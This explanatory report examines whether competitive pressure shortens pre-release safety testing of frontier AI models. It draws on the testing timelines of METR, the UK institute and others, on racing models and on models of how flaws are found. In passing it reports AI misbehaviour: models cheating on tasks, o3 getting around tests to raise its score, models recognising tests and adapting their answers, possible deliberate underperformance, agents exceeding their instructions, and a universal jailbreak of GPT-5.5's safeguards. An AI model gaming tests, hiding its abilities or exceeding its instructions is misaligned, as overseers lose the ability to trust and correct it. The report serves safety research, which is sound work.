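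Much therefore depends on what a company loses by launching second. An AI company has a strong reason to cut testing if launching a month after a rival would lose it most of its customers, but much less reason if customers switch back easily. The model also predicts that the most important projects attract the most rivals and so are harmed most by rushing, which would be worrying if it were true of the most capable AI models.

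Hill and Stein tested their predictions on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of their study period. They estimated each project's potential from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They judged quality by combining three technical measures, including how fine a detail the X-ray data could resolve. The archive calculates or checks these measures, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

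They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race with another team. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure would be worse than about three-quarters of low-potential ones.

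Identifiable races were uncommon, however. If a rise of 4 percentage points is a 60% increase, the starting rate was only about 7%. Most of the gap in quality must therefore come from fear of rivals who may not have existed, or from something other than competition. For example, important proteins might be harder to work with.

Hill and Stein checked for this by adjusting for the complexity of the protein, which barely changed their results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive government money to solve a wide variety of structures and have less reason to race. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. If important proteins were just harder, the groups' work on them should have suffered as much as everyone else's. It suffered less, which suggests that competition explains at least part of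 the gap. But the groups also differ from university laboratories in their funding and goals, so the comparison isn't as clean as a randomized experiment.

Hill and Stein also ran a randomized experiment in a survey of researchers from several fields. Researchers who were led to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports a causal link, though people may not do what they say in a survey.

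Later teams eventually recovered much of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. An AI company can also fix a rushed product later. But a poor-quality protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, whereas a dangerous model may injure people before anyone fixes it, and the study didn't measure injuries.

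Competition could weaken safety testing more than it weakens protein research. A protein structure is the scientist's product, and its quality scores are public. An AI company, however, can cut safety testing without making its product less capable, and customers may not notice.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners' employer decides how many hours they get for each application, and they aren't racing anyone, so studying them makes it easier to separate the effect of time from the effects of rivalry. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 US examiners through more than a million applications. Examiners get less time per application each time they move up a grade. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from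 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest.

When patent examiners had about half as much time, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several older documents.

Experience doesn't seem to explain why patent examiners grant more patents after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Grant rates jumped at promotion and eventually fell among examiners who stayed at the same grade. After more than eight years at the top grade, an examiner's rate was over five percentage points lower than on arrival. If experience made examiners more lenient,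 the rate should have kept rising. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, but grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, when only the pay and the hours allowed per application changed.

Granting more patents isn't necessarily a mistake, so Frakes and Wasserman checked how the same inventions fared at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions that US examiners approved after a promotion did less well there. This is good evidence that some of the extra patents were weak, though it doesn't show how many were invalid or what harm they did.

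In the study, lack of time led to approval because US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who runs out of time before finding the old document that would justify a rejection has to grant the patent. This is the most useful part of the study for AI, because AI releases mostly work the same way. Nobody in the United States has to prove that a model is safe before launching it, so a tester who runs out of time before finding a serious fault gives the company no reason to stop the launch.

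This would not happen if a company had to show that specific risks were low before it could release a model. Missing tests would then count against the release, and a shorter testing window could lead to more delays instead of more dangerous models.

Having fewer hours per application differs somewhat from facing a deadline. Examiners also have quotas that fall due every two weeks, and many used to finish a large share of their work just before then. In a later study, *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, the same two researchers found that this bunching fell substantially after 2011, when the patent office added bonuses based on daily measures of how long applications had been waiting. Much of the rush evidently came from how the office rewarded examiners rather than from the work itself.

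### What AI researchers can borrow

The hypothesis is worth applying to AI: when a rival's launch shortens a model's testing, the released model has more safety problems than it would have had on its original schedule. Pressure was associated with poorer work among protein scientists and patent examiners, and probably among drug regulators, although the evidence on regulators is more disputed. Pressure probably affects AI developers too, but the effect may be small because machines can do much of their testing.

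AI researchers could also borrow from the design of these studies. They could group releases by whether a rival had caused the release date to move, much as Carpenter's team grouped drugs by closeness to a deadline. Following Hill and Stein's comparison, they could add models from developers with little reason to race, such as publicly funded laboratories, if enough of them exist. They could adapt Frakes and Wasserman's use of foreign patent offices by asking a second group of testers, with more time, to examine the same model.

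The size of the effect can't be applied to AI releases, because there is no way to convert an odds ratio for drugs, a gap in the quality of protein structures or a rise in patents granted into extra incidents per release. Carpenter's two-month window doesn't apply either, because it covers the last fifth of a ten-month drug review, while the whole testing window for an AI model may be a week.

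## Finding out how long a model was tested and whether rivals set the date

The FDA's deadlines are public, so Carpenter and his critics could at least work from the same dates. An AI company announces when it releases a model and sometimes when an outside tester got access, but it seldom discloses the release date it originally planned. Anyone studying hurried releases has to work out how long the tests lasted, and then find out separately whether a rival influenced the timing.

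### What to write down

A researcher should make a separate entry for each tester of each model, because testers of the same model can get different amounts of time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the UK AI Security Institute and a week for its American counterpart.

The testing window is the easiest figure to find. It starts when testers first get access to the model, not when they are recruited, which may be months earlier. The window can be much longer than the useful testing time, so it also helps to know when testers got the version that the company released and when their results were due, because results that arrive after the launch decision can't change it.

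In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a log of the dates. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a newer one on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI said the newer checkpoint was the final one. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, and OpenAI released the model on November 19.

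The testing window was 15 days, and METR had the final checkpoint for 12 of them. But it collected its main results after the warning about the bug, when only two days remained before the preliminary report and seven before the release. A study that recorded the window as "two weeks" would be correct, but it would suggest that METR had more time to collect those results than it did.

The version also includes the safeguards around the model. In April 2026, six hours of expert red teaming by the UK institute turned up a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a whole class of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly check the final configuration. The institute's work should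 therefore be recorded as a test of the earlier safeguards, not of those in the released product.

Calendar days were a fair measure of effort when people did most of the testing by hand, but they are misleading once machines do much of it. METR ran an automated monitor over 385 of Codex-Max's attempts at METR's tasks, which flagged 27 as possible cheating. People read those 27 and confirmed that 14 were cheating. Without the monitor, they would have had to read all 385 to be equally thorough. Two weeks of testing in 2025 may therefore cover more than two months did in 2022.

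Staff-hours are a useful second measure. Ten people working for one week put in 400 hours, more than the roughly 320 hours that two people put in over four weeks. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a tester's staff stays the same size, which is reasonable for one organisation over a few months but not for comparing METR with a government institute. The record should also include the number of automated runs and the computing budget. METR, for instance, let Codex-Max process and write up to 32 million tokens on each attempt. Days still matter for work that extra staff can't speed up, such as building a harness.

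The kind of access testers had also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, the usual question-and-answer kind, from grey-box access, which adds some view of the model's internal workings or the ability to retrain it, and white-box access, which opens the system fully. A week of white-box access could easily be more useful than two weeks of black-box access. It also matters whether testers could use a version without safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, and learn what the company's own tests had found.

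The most valuable figure is how much time the company originally promised the tester, which hardly anyone publishes. A one-week test was cut short if the company had promised four weeks, but not if it had promised one. Contracts and scheduling emails would show which happened, so a researcher who can get only one confidential document from each tester should ask for the original schedule.

Counting from an evaluator's first day of access may not work for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Those evaluators would have no first day of access to a particular model, so a researcher would have to count the days they spent on it.

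### What companies and testers leave out

System cards usually describe the tests and their results at length, and many name the outside testers, but fewer give dates. As miclchen points out, nobody has disclosed how long outside testing lasted for many models. Staff-hours are disclosed even less often, though the UK institute's six hours on GPT-5.5 is an exception. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the number of tasks in its largest simulation and said that a model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally, but it did not say how long any of this took. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors.

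METR used to publish more about its testing than most evaluators. Its reports on GPT-5 and Codex-Max include dated logs, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no dates or hours (METR, 2026). The report does specify METR's access, which included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, as it does with its other outside testers. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It is unclear whether the review has anything to do with the missing dates.

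There are also fewer such reports. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six from 2025 that METR produced in partnership with developers, and only two from 2026, the later one in September. METR has put more of its effort into assessing the risks inside whole companies. That may well be a better use of its time, but it leaves less material for comparing one release with another.

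### Reported testing times since 2023

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days, and in some cases less than a week, to test OpenAI's o3 before its upcoming release, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its reporters spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that one tester called the shorter testing time "reckless". In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI put GPT-4o through its safety tests in about a week.

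The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* covers two further complaints in the Financial Times report. The first is that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as retraining a model to see how much it could help with biological weapons, but had done this only with older, less capable models. The second is that testers had worked on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

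The newspapers' figures don't match the official documents very well. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but it never said how long they had access. For GPT-4o, it reported that red teamers started in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch on May 13. The Post's figure of one week could still be right if outsiders explored early snapshots in the spring and staff ran the formal tests on a nearly finished model at the end.

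METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days according to the system card and three weeks according to METR, so only some testers had just "days". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR still thought it had been short of time, had used only simple harnesses, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. Some outsiders may have started earlier. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to try its next frontier models, with a deadline of January 10, 2025, three months before o3 came out. But it described the scheme as an addition to OpenAI's formal testing and didn't say how long the access would last.

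The table below lists the testing times that developers and testers have stated. Most come from miclchen, who compiled them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so anyone building a dataset should check them against the original cards.

| Model and release | Tester | Time stated | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months from the start of recruiting | Length of access unknown |
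| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch | Early snapshots as well as later ones |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended 3 days before launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Two accounts of the same work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Access began 4 weeks before launch |
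| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Main results came after a bug warning on day 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Included the final checkpoint |
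| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated | |

The testing windows in the table didn't shrink steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two. The UK institute had about a week with Anthropic's models twice, then three working days. Any large drop from the months of testing that GPT-4 received had happened by autumn 2024, before the o3 tests that made headlines. The public record doesn't allow a comparison for the strongest OpenAI models released since June 2026.

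Nearly all of these windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only recent model in the table to meet that minimum. METR got access on July 10 and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on August 7, though METR had shared its preliminary results by August 1.

A tester can also have a model for a while without managing to test it properly. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter. It declined to give a formal assessment because new experiments would have taken a long time to develop. In a simple list of outside testers, Apollo would look much like the others.

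### Whether a rival was the reason

Tests may be short for reasons other than pressure from rivals. OpenAI cites automation, and companies also release models more often. In 2025, METR spent about a week on GPT-4.5, three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks on Codex-Max, for a total of about nine weeks on OpenAI's models. If a company replaces one big release with four smaller ones, each gets a shorter test even when the testers are just as busy, and a small update may not need as much testing as GPT-4 did. Competition may explain why companies release more often, but that would be a different problem from a rival's launch cutting a planned test short.

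The best evidence of a competitive deadline would be that a company moved its planned release date earlier after a rival's announcement. Outsiders seldom know the planned date. For example, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it would make the model available "soon". If a company announced its date before a rival's launch, that is good evidence that it didn't choose the date in response to the launch, unless it had guessed the launch was coming.

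Researchers can count the days since a rival's last launch without any inside information, but companies now release models so often that many launches will be close together by chance. Suppose a company's rivals launch 30 models a year between them, at random times. The chance that any given release comes within a week after one of theirs is

1 − e^(−30 × 7/365) ≈ 44%

A researcher who found that 44% of releases followed a rival's within a week would therefore have no evidence that rivals influenced the dates. The count should be limited to models that compete for the same customers, but it should also include rivals' scheduled events, since a company may want to release its model first. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024. The timing is suggestive, but one case doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date because of the conference.

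Staff can say why a date moved, and most of the existing evidence comes from them. Eight people in a position to know told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Their number makes the claim harder to dismiss than a single source's account, but it is a claim about general hurry and doesn't identify a test that OpenAI cut after a particular launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of AI companies, "And they're all in a rush." He had left before the o3 tests, so his remark is better evidence about the company's culture than about that release.

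Other testimony is even less specific. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. But a company with no rivals might also prefer products to safety, because products make money. Amodei, who knows the pressure first-hand as the head of a frontier company, wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, but he didn't say that Anthropic had ever shortened a test because of it. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice", but didn't explain why.

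Some companies' written policies also allow them to respond to rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the update.

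It is easy to read too much into these clauses. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards and has no provision for cutting testing time. The first models OpenAI released under the new version were o3 and o4-mini, but its advisory group had decided that neither reached the framework's "High" level of danger, so there were no high-risk requirements to relax. If OpenAI announced an adjustment under the clause, that would be strong evidence of competitive pressure on its safeguards. Companies revise these policies, so a researcher needs the text that applied on the day of each release. OpenAI was still using version 2 when METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

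A researcher could use all this to grade releases. A release would count as clearly competitive only if documents or several well-placed people linked a change of date to a rival. It would count as possibly competitive if it came soon after a comparable launch and nobody had announced the date beforehand. On the public evidence, o3 falls somewhere between these two grades, and most of the other models in the table can't be graded.

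### What a racing model predicts

Economists have studied races for decades, and in 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, in which several teams compete to build a world-changing AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, its speed with no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster.

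A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It will hold back only if

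(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ ÷ e

Every team in the model judges the risk correctly, and none is reckless. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level s to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ ÷ e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

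Everyone also ends up worse off than necessary. When two teams don't yet know which of them will lead, each can expect the average of the winner's and loser's payoffs. If the winner's safety is 0.4, that average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. If both took full precautions, it would be 0.75. But when the teams are close, neither can take full precautions alone without risking the lead.

If the model is right, testing windows will be shortest when rivals are nearly level and a company would lose a lot by coming second. A researcher could check the effect of close competition by comparing each company's lead on standard capability tests with the time it gave its testers. This doesn't require knowing a company's motives, but a handful of windows from different testers would not be enough data.

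The model makes strong assumptions, however. It assumes one prize and one finishing line, whereas AI companies release models every few months and the runner-up keeps most of its customers. That would make e small, and the model predicts full precautions when e is small. It also assumes that safety slows every team in direct proportion, which is less true when a company can rent more machines for its tests. Finally, it assumes that an unsafe team loses nothing unless there is a disaster. The related model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers discover a team's carelessness and refuse its product, which gives the team a selfish reason to be careful.

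Different theoretical models also lead to different advice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and concluded that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. These models explain how competition could shorten testing, but their conclusions depend heavily on how each one sets up the race, and they can't establish that competition shortened testing at any real company.

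### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simplified race, each as a company against one other company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The race is based on a model from Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams that ignore precautions move faster but risk a setback to themselves, and the risk grows the more often they do so.

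In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

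These rules gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round game where both players always chose Safe, each would finish with 59 points. If one player switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win the whole prize and finish with 110.4 points. Even with the maximum setback risk set at 90%, one Unsafe round would carry only a 10% risk, so the player's expected score would be about 99.

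Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. Their other findings come from looking for patterns afterwards, so they are more likely to be due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. For players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe opponent, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not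 significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The larger problem is that nobody played without a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe also had the higher payoff in every round, whatever the opponent did. The experiment does offer a plausible account of how carelessness might spread once a race has begun. If that account holds for companies, a rival's visibly rushed launch would put more pressure on testing than a careful one, so researchers should record how long the rival tested its model as well as when it came out.

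### The model OpenAI held back

Rivals don't always set the release date. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its own test results, although it had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, aiming for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

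Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI postponed its new model, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's annual developer conference, a natural occasion to promote a new model, was due to open the next morning. That OpenAI still postponed the launch counts against any simple claim that AI companies release whatever they have once a rival moves.

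OpenAI may have lost relatively little by waiting, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it already had a very strong model on sale, and Sonnet 5.5 was a mid-range product for everyday work. OpenAI was also under pressure to wait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company in that position might hold back a model that it would otherwise have released.

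In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several outside scientists welcomed the decision. One of them, Fazl Barez of Oxford, said that such choices shouldn't rest only on a company's voluntary process, and that others need a way to find out how the company made them. The halt doesn't show whether OpenAI tested for long enough, because a company can rush its tests and still act on the results. The missing facts are when the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra began, how long OpenAI had meant them to last, and whether anyone had shortened them before the bad results came in.

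## Judging what a longer test would have found

If a company cuts a test from four weeks to one, we can't tell from the cut alone what another three weeks of testing would have found. Testers find some flaws on the first afternoon and would still miss others after a year, so the loss depends on which flaws the model has and which work the company dropped.

### A simple model of discovery

Suppose a model has one particular flaw, and its testers have the same small chance of finding it every day. Call the average time they would need τ (the Greek letter tau). The chance that they find the flaw within t days is then

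1 − exp(−t/τ)

where exp(−t/τ) is the chance that they are still looking after t days. Each extra day adds a little less than the one before, because it can only catch a flaw that the earlier days missed.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If τ is 60 days, testers have an 11% chance of finding the flaw in 7 days, a 30% chance in 21 days and a 95% chance in 180 days. Other flaws are easier or harder to find, and a shorter test affects them differently:

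| Average time to find the flaw | Chance of finding it in 7 days | Chance of finding it in 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 15 days | 37% | 85% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% |
| 2 years | 1% | 4% |

When a company cuts testing from four weeks to one, it most reduces its chance of finding flaws that take about two weeks to find. The cut barely changes the chance of finding a flaw that takes two days, which testers would probably still find in one week, or one that takes two years, which they would probably miss even in four weeks.

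Now suppose a model has ten flaws that take two days each to find on average, and ten that take 60. Testers would find about 11 in the first week and only about three more over the next three weeks. A manager who saw the findings slow to one a week might reasonably think the work was almost done, even though about six flaws had not been found.

The formula also shows that a clean result can be weak evidence that a flaw is absent. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the 60-day flaw should lower that estimate only to 47% if testers look for a week without finding it, and to about 5% if they look for 180 days. A company may write "we found no evidence of this behaviour" in both cases.

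The model probably understates how much a longer test helps, because it assumes that testers are as productive on the first day as on the last. If they spend five days building a harness, a 7-day window leaves two days to look for flaws and a 28-day window leaves 23. The chance of finding the 60-day flaw is then 3% in the short window and 32% in the long one. For very long tests, the model may overstate the benefit of extra time, since testers eventually run out of new things to try.

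### Adding testers instead of days

In this model, ten times the effort for seven days equals 70 days of ordinary testing, which would find the 60-day flaw 69% of the time. But this is true only if the testers can do all of the work in parallel. If they have to do half of it in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the last, ten times the staff would speed up only the other half. The team would then work about 1.8 times as fast and have a 19% chance of finding the flaw in a week.

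How far a company can make up for lost days therefore depends on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | What limits it | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Computing power | Yes, often to hours |
| Red teaming | People with the right skills | Partly, if more such people are available |
| Trials with human participants | Recruiting, and the time each person needs for the task | Only a little; a trial usually takes weeks |
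| Long agent tasks | The length of each run, and the work of building the tasks | More runs can go side by side, but each run takes as long as before |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives a model extra training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to help. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. METR could in principle have run all the participants on the same day, but it would still have needed the full eight hours to measure what people achieve in that time. A trial of whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure likewise has to last at least as long as the procedure.

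Companies can also make more time for testing by starting it earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, though it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Early access would let testers finish the slow preparation well before launch, though they would still have to check the final version for new flaws.

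### Models that outgrow their tests

Testers can build long tasks before they get a model, so a short testing window may not do much damage if good tasks are ready. METR's experience in 2026 suggests they may not be ready.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more, and the latest models already failed relatively few of them. It then estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the tasks were long enough to help determine the time horizon.

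With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

By November, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that time horizons had doubled every four months in METR's original results. At that rate, models would take about eight months to catch up with tasks four times as long.

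Building such a set is slow. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that timing people on two of the older task sets had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. AI doesn't seem able to take over the design work yet. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to devise new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

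If a new model passes nearly every task the testers have, an extra three weeks won't help, because they can't build and check harder tasks that quickly. They would have needed the money and staff for that work months earlier.

### What testers have found, and when

GPT-4 is the best-known case for long tests. According to TechBriefly (2025), people involved in the work said they had six months with the model and discovered concerning abilities only after two months. If they are right, a one-week test at the same pace would have missed those abilities.

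But two months of access can include much less than two months of work. The outside experts on GPT-4 each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing it, spread over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). One of them, Kahn, who looked at how the model might help with disinformation and hacking, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, 2023) that she had spent about 10 hours on it directly. A full-time tester could do 40 hours in a week. Some of the two months may therefore have been spent waiting for the right expert to try the right thing, and a better-organised test might have found the same problems sooner. Still, OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain GPT-4 before the launch, and a single crowded week would have left no time for that.

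One discovery after two months also barely narrows down τ. If we treat it as a single draw from the model above, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 16 days to more than six years. The 60 days in the example is a guess within that range.

Some flaws turn up much faster. The UK institute's experts found their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. METR had limited time with o3 but still found that it had a "high propensity" to get around tests to raise its score (TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*). The discovery model predicts this, since an AI that cheats often will probably do so within a few days of testing.

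These cases can't give a reliable rate of flaws per day, because testers publish the flaws they find but seldom report how long they searched without finding any. A jailbreak found in six hours becomes well known, while another team's six weeks of unsuccessful testing may not.

Testers and developers could produce better evidence with little extra effort. If testers logged the date of every finding in a long test, a researcher could count how many came by day 7. A developer could also plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and time how long testers take to find it.

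Comparing the flaws found by two teams working separately gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the flaws the first team missed, its 10 are about half of all the flaws, which makes about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.

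### What more time can't fix

A test may miss a flaw no matter how long it runs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world.

Tests often make a model look more useful than it is because they leave out the complications of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Tests can also make a model look less useful than it is. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which AI agents correctly aimed for the score their instructions had set and lost marks for it. Running a badly designed test for longer makes the result more precise but no more relevant, though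 extra time does help if testers use it to check the test itself.

A harder problem is that models can recognize tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

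If a model recognizes nine in ten tests and behaves well in all of those, only a tenth of the testing can reveal a flaw. A flaw that would have taken an average of 60 days to find would then take 600, and 180 days of testing would have only a 26% chance of finding it. If the model recognizes every test, more days of the same kind of testing won't find the flaw and may make people more confident in a false result.

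Better access is likely to help more than extra time here. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

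Other failures are too rare to appear in tests. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a simulation as large as OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks would have about a 5% chance of producing one. If the public then had ten million conversations a day with the model, it would fail dangerously about ten times a day.

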